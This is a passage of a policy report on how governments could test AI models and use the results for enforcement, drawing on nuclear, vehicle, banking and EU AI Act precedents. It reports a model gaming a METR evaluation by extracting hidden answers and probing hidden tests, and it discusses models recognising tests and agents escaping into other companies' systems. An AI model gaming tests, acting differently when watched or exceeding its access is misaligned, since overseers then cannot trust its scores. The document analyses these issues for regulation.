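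But expertise would not have solved everything, because several governments resisted stricter rules. The final limit let new cars emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, though the nominal limit was 80. The inquiry found no technical justification for the gap. Diesels made up more than half of new car sales in almost every member state, so European governments had more to lose from strict enforcement than American ones did. Comparing Europe with the US therefore cannot show how much of Europe's failure came from the way it organised testing.

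Members of the European Parliament backed a new EU agency to oversee vehicle approvals, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment's *Dieselgate inquiry backs establishment of EU testing regulator*. In its reply to the inquiry, the European Commission (2017) described plans to add staff at the Joint Research Centre to run verification tests under revised approval rules.

### France moves its nuclear experts into the regulator

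France used to have a separate expert body for nuclear safety, but merged it with the regulator. The Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), created in 2001, did research and assessed the safety of nuclear sites. The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), an independent regulator created in 2006, used those assessments to decide what operators had to do. On 1 January 2025 the two became the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), which took over all of ASN's work and almost all of IRSN's, according to ASNR (2026).

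The government wanted quicker decisions and a stronger pool of skills because it planned new reactors and expected many more applications. The full title of the May 2024 law describes the reform as a response to the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry. ASN could already call on IRSN's experts, so the reform is a test of whether a regulator works better with experts on its own staff than with experts in a separate body.

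Parliament was slow to agree. Deputies rejected a first attempt in March 2023, complaining that the government had not prepared it properly. OPECST, the parliamentary office for science and technology, then examined the system. In a report that July, it stressed that any reform should keep expertise separate from decisions and ensure that the experts' findings are published.

Unions had a more basic objection. CGT's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN* argued that whoever makes a decision should not control the risk assessment before it. An expert whose manager has promised a quick answer may feel pressure to find that a reactor is safe enough. If the expert works outside the regulator and publishes a critical opinion, the regulator has to explain in public why it disagrees.

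The law required ASNR to separate the two kinds of work in its internal rules, and its president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, presented a draft to OPECST in January 2025. Under the draft, one person leads the expert assessment of a case and another manages the case through to a decision. The two discuss the question at the start and share information throughout. But the separation applies only within each case, so an engineer could assess the safety of one reactor and then help prepare an order about another.

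Maxime Laisney, a deputy who would have preferred to keep two organisations, asked for separate units with separate chains of command. He doubted that people could keep switching between the two roles, and thought operators might speak less openly to someone preparing a decision than to an expert. Abadie refused (Assemblée nationale, *Présentation du projet de règlement intérieur de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire*, 2025). He said that both jobs need engineers with the same skills, and that some groups, such as the specialists in human and organisational factors, were too small to divide.

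On openness, Stéphanie Guénot Bresson, one of Abadie's fellow commissioners, said that she and her colleagues had asked operators about mixed teams of experts and case officers, and the operators did not seem worried. This is weak evidence, since a company is unlikely to tell its regulator that it plans to be less frank. She also said that in complex cases experts and case officers had already attended the same meetings with operators. If so, the old separation protected less candor than Laisney assumed, and the merger put less of it at risk.

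Deputies also worried about transparency. ASNR intends to publish expert opinions together with the decisions they inform, so the public can compare the two only after the decision has been made. The draft set no deadline for publishing opinions that do not lead to a decision, and three deputies asked for one. Abadie preferred to leave the details to internal procedures because changing the formal rules would be difficult.

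About three-quarters of the workforce are employees on private-law contracts. Their representatives gave the first draft an unfavourable opinion but approved of the later changes. The civil servants' representatives declined to give an opinion after managers refused to guarantee that civil servants' share of the workforce would stay the same.

The merger also did not make expertise cheaper. The reform came with pay rises worth €15.7 million. Because France had not yet adopted a budget for 2025, the new authority started without some of the tax revenue that had funded IRSN. Abadie thought the gap was manageable but could soon cause strain.

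The first reviews come mostly from ASNR itself. Its director general, Gupta (2026), reported in *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions* that the authority had kept all its work going and opened a single crisis centre. But after fourteen months it had not finished reorganising its core technical departments, and the departments for staff, finance and computing had taken on a lot of extra work. He gave no figures on whether ASNR decided cases faster or found more faults than its predecessors. Specialists were still scarce, and he wanted people to be able to move between ASNR and the companies it regulates, within ethical rules. The authority was to send parliament a second report on the reform in 2026, and regulators from other countries will review it in 2027.

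### Japan's earlier merger

Japan made a similar change in 2014, when it merged its nuclear safety experts into the regulator. After the Fukushima disaster, it had replaced its discredited nuclear regulator with a more independent one, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), but the technical experts were still in a separate body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), which dated from 2003. Being separate had not made JNES independent of industry. The Mainichi newspaper obtained documents showing that JNES had copied an inspection manual from a fuel supplier it was supposed to inspect.

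The NRA absorbed JNES on 1 March 2014. It gained 384 staff and grew to about 1,000, according to The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014). World Nuclear News' *More manpower for Japanese regulator* (2014) presents the merger mainly as a way to get the people the NRA needed to oversee the clean-up at Fukushima and decide which other reactors could restart.

Almost two years later, a team of 24 from the International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed the NRA. The team praised the regulator's independence and transparency but thought it still needed more technical competence, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* (2016). The team also wanted better inspection skills and a change in the law to make inspections more flexible. Moving several hundred engineers into the regulator had evidently not given it all the skills it needed.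 The review could not show whether the NRA would have been weaker without the engineers, because nobody had assessed the two bodies in the same way before the merger.

### China ties testing to permission

China has gone further than the EU by making a government test part of the process for launching AI services. Its July 2023 rules cover services that can influence public opinion, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the process and can keep a service offline.

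Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* draws on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers from the spring of 2024. A company submits its own test results and creates accounts so that provincial officials can try the model. If the officials don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and the officials try it again. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this testing, and sources disagreed about whether provincial offices tested models themselves or only forwarded the documents. The procedures also changed often.

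Companies run their own tests against a detailed standard. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, describes a May 2024 draft that lists 31 risks, with most emphasis on political content. A developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The model must refuse more than 95% of the questions the developer has marked for refusal. NetEase, which sells help with compliance, recommended at least 5,000 questions and a refusal rate of 97%, because provincial officials often asked for more than the standard required.

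CNBC reports that the CAC limits how many questions a model may decline during its tests, so a model can't pass by refusing everything. It must also give politically acceptable answers. The officials' questions and how they mark the answers are not public. One company told the Financial Times that it failed its first round for reasons it did not understand and passed after "guessing and adjusting" (summarised in Euronews, 2024).

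Making release depend on the test gives the CAC strong leverage. A company that wants to launch will keep changing its model until officials are satisfied, so the CAC does not need to prove a violation or impose a fine. Services that skip the process risk removal in enforcement sweeps, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The same leverage would let officials block a company for bad reasons, and a company that cannot see the criteria would have trouble challenging the decision.

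Chinese companies have still released large numbers of services under this process. The CAC had registered 64 by December 2023, 302 a year later (Cui, 2025) and 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). These figures don't measure how strict the tests are, because the government does not publish how many services failed or were withdrawn, but they suggest that the work has grown quickly. In 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering thorough tests only for high-risk models. Joining testing to enforcement does not remove the shortage of testers if every service needs a test before release.

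One effect is that Chinese chatbots commonly decline to discuss political subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. An expert working on one chatbot told the Financial Times that developers add a separate layer that replaces problematic answers in real time. A chatbot can therefore satisfy the regulator even though the underlying model can still produce the banned material.

There is less evidence that the tests make models safer in other ways. The May 2024 draft of the standard dropped an earlier instruction for developers to pay attention to models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons. It also did not require anyone to try to trick a model into giving a forbidden answer. Brookings cites a study by the security firm Enkrypt AI, which found DeepSeek's R1 model more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and material related to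 chemical and biological weapons. Brookings also notes that DeepSeek follows China's political content rules well. The Enkrypt study is one firm's comparison of one Chinese model, but both observations fit what the regulator asks developers to test.

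## What a test result must show before it can support a binding decision

A Chinese developer can fail the internet regulator's test without learning why. In the EU and the US, a developer can challenge a fine or a ban in court, where the authority has to show how it reached its result.

A test that only informs people can be fairly rough. For example, organisations benefit from the basic security advice that AISI gave after testing Claude Mythos Preview, even if AISI overestimated the model. But if officials ban a model because of a mistaken result, the developer loses sales, its customers lose a product, and nobody is any safer. Officials therefore need better evidence for a ban than for a warning, and they should expect a well-funded company to look for every weakness in that evidence.

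### What a binding decision needs

To support a fine or a ban over what a model can do, a test result needs:

1. an identified model version, because developers may give several versions the same name;
2. a threshold stated beforehand, so that officials can't choose a limit after seeing the score;
3. a repeatable method, so that another team running the same test would get a similar result;
4. reported uncertainty, because a score slightly over the limit may be there by chance;
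5. a link from the score to harm, so that the limit protects someone;
6. preserved records of the prompts, settings and outputs, including runs in which nothing went wrong;
7. a chance for the company to contest the result, since its engineers may know about a fault that the testers missed.

AI testers can't yet supply all of this routinely. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" and that results often carry unreported uncertainty. They would have an oversight body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model's score on one day. For instance, a regulator wouldn't need a capability threshold to fine a developer for skipping a required test. But a developer could follow every process and still release a dangerous model. A government that wants to stop such a release will have to rely on test results at some point.

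### Three completions or six

In the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) first published test, Mythos Preview finished the 32-step simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

Suppose a law barred the release of any model that completes this attack in at least half of its attempts. The earlier version scored below that limit, with 3 successes in 10 attempts, and the newer one scored above it, with 6 in 10. But ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's long-run success rate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the range of success rates consistent with a small sample, is about 11–60% for the earlier version and 31–83% for the newer one. Both ranges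 include 50%, so neither result shows which side of the limit the version is on.

The results don't firmly show that the newer version is better at this attack either. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of three or more completions would arise by chance about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The newer version is probably better, because it also finished AISI's second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had not finished it. A regulator could combine several tests in this way, but it would have to say in advance how much each one counts.

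More attempts would narrow the range. If the newer version kept succeeding 60% of the time, the regulator would need about 100 attempts to put the whole range above 50%. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take 10 billion tokens. For the earlier version, the regulator would need only about 30 attempts to put the whole range below 50%, because its success rate of 30% is further from 50%.

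A different limit could make the original ten attempts conclusive. If completing the attack even once put a model over the limit, both versions would be over it. The law would then have to specify how many attempts and tokens testers may use. Otherwise, a regulator with a large budget could find a model over the limit after the developer had honestly found it under.

The two versions of Mythos Preview also show why an order must identify a model by more than its name. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they had seen results for an early internal version. The users Anthropic selected had received a much stronger version. A regulator could avoid this confusion by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested and requiring the developer to keep a copy of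 them.

Even a success rate of 90% would not show that a model could harm a well-defended company, because AISI's simulated network has no defenders. Lawmakers could deal with this by setting a legal limit on the test score, much like a speed limit. Police have to prove how fast a driver was going, but not that the driver would have hit someone. Lawmakers would still have to justify the limit when they set it, and they have much less evidence about how test scores relate to real harm than traffic engineers have about speed.

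### One model, three time horizons

Sometimes the scoring rule matters even more than the number of attempts. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to score its work. The table shows how METR's estimate changed depending on how it treated these attempts, and what each estimate would mean under a hypothetical legal limit of 24 hours.

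| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | Against a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | Probably under |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Probably over |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range METR considers reliable | Over |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. If the limit were 4 hours, the scoring rule would matter much less, because all three estimates and both intervals are above that limit. Whoever decides how to score cheating would determine the outcome of the case if the limit were 24 hours.

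How a test should score cheating depends on what the limit is for. If lawmakers want to know whether a model can do long software projects as instructed, an attempt that steals the answer should fail. But if they worry about models getting round restrictions, the same attempt is evidence of that ability. If METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, became a legal rule, a model could stay under a capability limit by cheating more.

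The scale also becomes less reliable towards the top, where a legal limit would probably be. Only six of the tasks AISI uses to estimate time horizons for cybersecurity take a person eight hours or more. AISI has few timings of real people doing the tasks, and most of the task lengths are expert estimates. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six long tasks, even with a low token limit. Testers would need harder tasks to measure how far such a model exceeds an eight-hour limit.

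METR still reached a view on the risk. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research, partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI supplied. That is a sensible basis for advice, but a regulator would find it harder to defend a decision that relied on the developer's own scores.

METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

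### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it detects the test. The most advanced models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues write in *EvalDetectBench* (2026).

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does, though. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises mixed findings from earlier research. It cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who found that only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the settings compared, and Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that behaviour changed little when models mentioned that they were in a test.

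*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator thought the test results would be unreliable.

A good test result is less useful to an enforcer than a bad one. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may be more dangerous than its score suggests, so the score is weak grounds for clearing it. A failure still counts even if the model recognised the test, but a developer could cite research on test recognition to argue that its agent attacked a simulated network only because it knew the network wasn't real. Records of how the model behaves in ordinary use would help a regulator answer that argument.

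### The right to reply in the EU

The European Commission must let a developer raise objections like these before fining it. The implementing regulation that sets out the procedure took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The safeguards begin when the Commission appoints an outside expert to run tests. It must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months and any earlier tests the expert ran for the Commission. Experts declare their interests and must stay independent throughout the appointment.

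The developer can object to an expert in writing. But under the European Commission's regulation, an objection gives the Commission grounds to end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. Showing reasonable doubt may therefore not be enough to remove the expert. This standard may be hard on developers, but a lower one would let a company delay an evaluation by challenging one expert after another.

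If the case goes ahead, the developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing to the preliminary findings. The reply can have up to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or nearly 40,000 words in total. Annexes that only contain evidence don't count towards the limit if their number and length are proportionate.

Time is probably a bigger constraint than space. A developer that wanted to repeat a long agent test 100 times would have three weeks to find staff, design the comparison, run it and explain the results. It can ask for an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission will consider whether the delay would harm the investigation. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late.

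The developer can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. A limited number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may generally see the whole file unredacted, but they can't share the contents with the developer's employees. This protects other companies' secrets, but it also keeps the full evidence from the engineers who know the model best. The outside team has one week after gaining access to request versions it can share with the developer.

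Anyone who voluntarily supplies documents agrees that the Commission may give the accused developer access to them under these rules. In the invented case, the company whose system the agent entered might hand over logs that reveal weak points in its own network. The Commission can ask the company to identify and justify each claim of confidentiality, and may treat the information as non-confidential if the company doesn't. The same rules would apply to a private laboratory that had tested the model and volunteered its results. This may discourage some people from volunteering evidence, but the developer needs to see the evidence in order to answer it.

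### Contesting a test without logs

File access matters most if the Commission has made the developer switch off its logs during the test. The developer then has no record of what the testers asked or how its model answered, so it depends on the testers' records.

The developer might not get all of the test records. The right of access doesn't extend to the Commission's internal documents, and the Commission might argue that the raw records are internal if its own staff ran the test. Suppose the agent escaped in 6 of 40 runs, and the preliminary findings cite only the records of those six. The developer would receive those six, subject to redactions, but it would also need the other 34 to work out how often the escape happens and whether the six runs had the same faulty setting. There is an exception for information that the Commission needs to prove an infringement, but it doesn't help a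 developer get records for its defence.

The developer could instead try to repeat the test on its own copy of the model, but it would need the exact version, prompts, tools and settings. Even then, it might get a different result because models don't behave identically in every run, and the Commission could reply that the difference proves nothing about the original test.

The regulation does not expressly require testers to record their work. The Commission could solve most of the problem voluntarily by recording every run and giving the full record to the developer's outside experts along with the preliminary findings. The test would be over by then, so secrecy would matter less, although the Commission might want to reuse the questions. If it withheld records that the developer needed, a court might decide that the developer had no fair chance to reply.

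### What EU courts would examine

A developer can ask the EU's courts to annul a Commission decision. Judges don't rerun the test, and they leave the Commission some room for judgment on complex technical matters. But in *Tetra Laval*, a merger case from 2005, the Court of Justice held that they must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the Commission's conclusions. A decision that treated 6 completions out of 10 as proof of a success rate above 50% would be open to challenge on the last point.

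The courts have more freedom over the size of a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase it, so a developer that appeals could end up paying more.

A court can annul a Commission decision if the technical analysis behind it is flawed. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion over discounts it gave to computer makers, relying in part on an economic test of whether an equally efficient competitor could have matched them. The EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022 because it found errors in how the Commission had applied the test, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024. Economists had been developing such tests for decades, whereas AISI's network simulation is a few years old at most.

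### What American courts have required of vehicle tests

American courts dealt with similar questions when the government began setting safety standards for cars. In the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), carmakers challenged a standard that would have required cars to protect passengers automatically in a crash, which in practice meant airbags. The government planned to check compliance by crashing cars with dummies inside. Congress had required safety standards to be "stated in objective terms".

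The federal appeals court took this to mean that a test must produce identical results when its conditions are exactly repeated. Compliance also had to depend on instrument readings, not people's opinions. The dummy's specification failed this requirement. It allowed a stiff or flexible neck, which affected the force measured on the dummy's head, and was too vague about how to build the head and chest.

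The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the government agency responsible, had called the dummy the best available. It had also promised not to hold a failed test against a carmaker if differences between dummies had caused the result. The court called this assurance "illusory" because officials would have had to judge in each case whether the dummies had caused the failure.

The court accepted that NHTSA could require safety technology that carmakers had not yet perfected, but it did not think carmakers should have to invent the test too. It struck down the test dummy specification and told the agency to delay the requirement until a reasonable time after issuing a better specification. Judge William Miller, who dissented in part, thought the majority had defined "objective" too broadly and that its ruling would indefinitely postpone a device that could save lives.

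Many AI tests would fail the court's definition if a judge applied it literally, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. A regulator could come closer to meeting it by measuring the success rate over a fixed number of attempts. This would suit AISI's network attack test, since the model either takes over the network or doesn't. It would suit METR's time horizon less well, because testers have to decide which attempts involved cheating. The ruling interprets one phrase in one statute, so it wouldn't automatically apply to AI, but Congress could use the same phrase in an AI law.

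Real incidents can also be weak evidence if nobody can explain them. NHTSA claimed that the rear wheels of General Motors' 1980 X-cars locked too early when drivers braked, which could make the cars spin. It sought a $4 million fine and a recall of all 1.1 million X-cars GM had sold of that model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). NHTSA lost at trial and again on appeal, in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988).

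The agency had over 4,000 complaints, evidence from 53 drivers, and internal documents showing GM knew about brake problems before it began production. GM and NHTSA also tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars. The X-cars' brakes performed as well as or better than the competitors', and no test reproduced the skids drivers had described.

Cars also skid because of wet roads, worn tyres and hard braking, so NHTSA had to show that these skids happened in conditions where a car without a defect would not have skidded. The drivers could describe their skids, but they couldn't reliably tell whether the car or the road had caused them.

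Counting complaints didn't solve the problem, because NHTSA had released a film of an X-car spinning out of control, which an estimated 53 million people saw on television. In the next two weeks, GM and NHTSA received more reports of skidding X-cars than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast, they had received only 124 complaints about the 611,651 cars still in dispute after GM's earlier recalls, a rate similar to that for other cars NHTSA had investigated without finding a defect.

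In an earlier case about pickup trucks, the court held that a significant number of broken wheels could prove a defect without an engineering explanation, because wheels don't normally break.

If an AI agent breaks into another company's system without being told to, the case resembles the broken wheel, because software doesn't normally do that. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice is closer to the skid, because the user's prompts may have caused it. In that case, a regulator would want to try the same prompts on comparable models. The regulators in the Volkswagen case made a stronger case than NHTSA did, partly because their own tests ruled out the company's innocent explanations.

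NHTSA also handled the investigation badly. The GAO (1983), Congress's audit office, found that NHTSA had delayed or omitted many steps in its own guidelines. The guidelines were unclear about when to show test reports to the manufacturer or the public. Before its first case, an AI regulator would need to decide when to share test results, because publishing them early could warn users but might also prompt many complaints that prove nothing.

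The government filed its case in August 1983, the trial took 113 court days, and the appeal ended in March 1988. An AI developer would probably have replaced the model several times in that time, so a regulator would need interim measures to have much effect on the model itself. A defeat can also affect other cases. The GAO reported in 1990 that NHTSA had closed one defect investigation because it lost a federal appeal, and three more because they were similar.

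### One agency as investigator and judge

A company may distrust even a well-designed test if the people who ran it also decide the case. American law generally allows one agency to both investigate a case and decide it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), which concerned a state medical board, the Supreme Court held that combining these functions does not by itself violate due process. A company would have to show some further reason to expect bias.

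In many formal hearings, the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, bars an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case from helping to decide that case or a factually related one. *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, an appeals court ruling, describes this rule as an effort to minimise the unfairness of combining the roles. The employee may still appear in public proceedings as a witness or lawyer. If an AI agency worked this way, its testers could present their results at a hearing, where the developer could challenge them, but they couldn't tell the decision-maker in private that the results were stronger than they looked.

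This separation applies only below the level of agency heads, as *Separation of Functions* (1984) explains, so the heads may approve an investigation and later decide the case. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that a later Supreme Court ruling, *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), raises a substantial question about part of this arrangement. The court held that a judge should not have taken part in a man's case because, as a prosecutor years earlier, he had approved seeking the death penalty against him. The ruling did not address agencies, so *Withrow* remains the accepted rule for them. But in 2024 the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that a company or person accused of securities fraud has the right to a jury trial if the regulator seeks a fine. An American AI agency might therefore have to persuade a jury that its test was sound.

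The EU's implementing regulation has no equivalent rule about who may advise on a decision. It requires outside experts to be independent of developers, but it doesn't bar officials who ran a test from helping to draft the decision that relies on it. The commissioners who adopt that decision are unlikely to have seen the test, so they would depend on those officials to explain its weaknesses. If the officials understated the weaknesses, the developer would have to point them out in its written reply or go to court, possibly after the Commission had taken its model off the market.

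## Arrangements between full merger and full separation

A government has several options between testers who help draft orders and testers who never speak to an enforcer. It can write a rule about which findings pass between testers and enforcers, or give testers a legal right to see models but no power to fine anyone. It can also station examiners inside companies, or put private testers under a public authority. Each design addresses a different weakness of full merger or full separation, and a government could combine several.

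### A written rule for referral

When the testing institute and the regulator are separate, a written referral rule lets testers and developers know in advance which findings the institute must report to the regulator, how quickly, and what the regulator may use them for. Without one, testers who find a serious fault in a model decide case by case whether to report it, and the developer can't know beforehand what will happen to anything it admits.

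State workplace safety consultants in the US must tell the enforcement authority about serious hazards that employers don't fix, even if the danger isn't imminent. For a less urgent hazard, the consultant and the employer agree on a deadline for fixing it, and the consultant reports the hazard only if the employer misses the deadline. Employers can therefore keep most findings from inspectors by fixing the hazards on time.

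A similar rule for AI might give testers 24 hours to report an agent that is still active in someone else's system. They would report a jailbreak only if the developer had not fixed it by an agreed date. The rule could let the regulator use a reported finding to delay a release or order a repair, but not to impose a fine.

The earlier numerical example gives a rough limit on how many findings testers could pass to the regulator before developers stopped looking for faults. In that example, a developer that could choose not to search its logs would search and disclose only if its risk of a penalty after disclosure was below 20%. If the regulator penalised half of the developers referred to it, testers could refer up to 40% of disclosures. Banning fines would let testers refer more, although a developer might fear a delayed launch as much as a fine.

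A tester with 24 hours to report an alarming result may not have time to repeat the test, and a few attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. The regulator could treat the first notice as a reason to ask questions and wait for stronger evidence before issuing a lasting order.

No rule can remove all of the testers' discretion, because somebody has to decide whether a fault is "serious". Testers who depend on developers to grant access voluntarily have a reason to decide that it isn't. Publishing the number of faults referred to the enforcer each year would help outsiders notice if an institute never referred any.

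### A right of access without a power to punish

The main weakness of voluntary testing is that developers can refuse access, as AISI's exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 shows. A law could require developers to open their models and logs to an institute while leaving fines to another body. American accident investigators can already compel access to evidence but can't issue fines. The same is true of a newer body in English healthcare, which must also keep much of what it learns secret.

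The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, independent since October 2023, investigates failures in patient care, and its reports don't assign blame. It can enter premises and demand documents and answers, and anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. The law generally bars it from disclosing what people tell it, but it can share information to address a serious and continuing safety risk, and the High Court can order disclosure. A nurse therefore has to answer its questions, but the answers normally don't reach the nurse's employer or professional regulator.

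An AI institute with similar powers could not fine a developer over an escaped agent, but a court could punish the developer for hiding the logs. This would make hiding an incident riskier without adding a penalty for disclosure. Testers would still benefit from the developer's openness, because there may be billions of runs to search and its engineers know where to start.

The law would have to cover more than the model a company is about to sell. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its agents, which testers can't learn by examining the model alone. Apollo does this kind of work inside companies, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the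 break-ins of 2026 did begin in developers' own test environments.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which companies to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recommend placing duties on companies based on, for instance, their yearly spending on AI research, instead of on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They point out that OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below a threshold California considered in 2024. A right of access tied to the company would also cover models it uses internally and never releases.

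For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies voluntarily shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and described how they monitored those models. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. A statute could take that approval power away from the companies.

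An institute that gains access this way still can't stop a dangerous release. Like American accident investigators, it can only recommend action and press a regulator to take it.

### Resident examiners in American banks

The largest American banks have teams of government examiners assigned to them all year, often working in the banks' offices. The examiners come from the authorities that can sanction the bank, such as the Federal Reserve, and obstructing an examination is a federal crime. When examiners find a weakness, they usually send the bank's managers a written finding with a deadline. If the bank doesn't fix the problem, the authority can negotiate an informal agreement, issue a public order or impose a fine.

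Examination findings and a bank's overall rating are confidential by law, and the bank generally may not publish them. This keeps them from competitors and from depositors, who might panic. The authority can still use them against the bank, so a banker who fears a fine has little more protection than a developer talking to the EU's AI Office. For AI, this design would most help developers that withhold information to protect trade secrets.

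Nobody can measure how much banks hide from their examiners, and the best-documented cases come from scandals, which aren't typical. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost over $6 billion on its London office's trades. Its main federal supervisor had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the bank had left figures on the office's performance out of its regular reports while the losses grew. It also found that the examiners had failed to follow up repeated breaches of the bank's risk limits.

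There is better evidence that examiners' attention is useful. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from examiners, with banks of similar size in other districts. The closely watched banks had less risky loans but did not grow more slowly or earn less. The study can't show whether their managers were more candid or more careful.

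The 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank gives more reason to doubt that a merged authority would act quickly. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. Officials had begun preparing an informal enforcement agreement in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed.

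The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also said supervisors had underestimated the bank's problems as it grew and had not made it fix them quickly enough. It described weaker rules after a 2018 law and pressure on staff to collect more evidence before acting. The GAO also concluded in 2023 that regulators had been too slow to escalate.

The examiners therefore had compelled access, knew about many of the weaknesses, and worked for an authority that could give orders. A referral rule with deadlines might have helped even inside that single authority, because a finding left open too long would have gone automatically to someone responsible for enforcement.

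Confidentiality also kept depositors and investors from seeing how many warnings the bank had received. Publishing the warnings might have started the run earlier, which is a good reason for secrecy in banking. A developer's customers can't cause a comparable collapse by learning that its agents escape, so there is less reason in AI to hide that a finding exists. Testers would still need to withhold details that help attackers.

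### FINRA and a similar body for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers, licenses them and watches the markets for manipulation. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that member fees fund it. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm that loses its appeal to the SEC can go to a federal court.

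FINRA's staff can inspect a broker's records, and FINRA can then fine, suspend or expel the broker. It combines examining and punishing much as the AI Office does, but it is a private body. Adopting a "FINRA for AI" would settle who pays for oversight, but it would not separate testers from enforcers unless its designers added that separation.

American courts limit what a private body can enforce without government review. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a broker through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because it found that the Constitution probably requires that review. If a private AI body tried to block a release, the developer could make a similar argument, and waiting for a government review could delay enforcement when only two weeks are available.

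Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposes a body that would define "frontier" models by their scores on tests it updates regularly. Companies would share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. This review would become compulsory for models from any country, but only once the tests had proved reliable. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would eventually build its own secret ones so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

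The body Demis Hassabis proposed would get most of its money from industry, because it would need expensive computers and would compete with developers for staff. He wanted it operating "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, preferred a federal agency modelled on the aviation regulator that could block releases from the day it opened.

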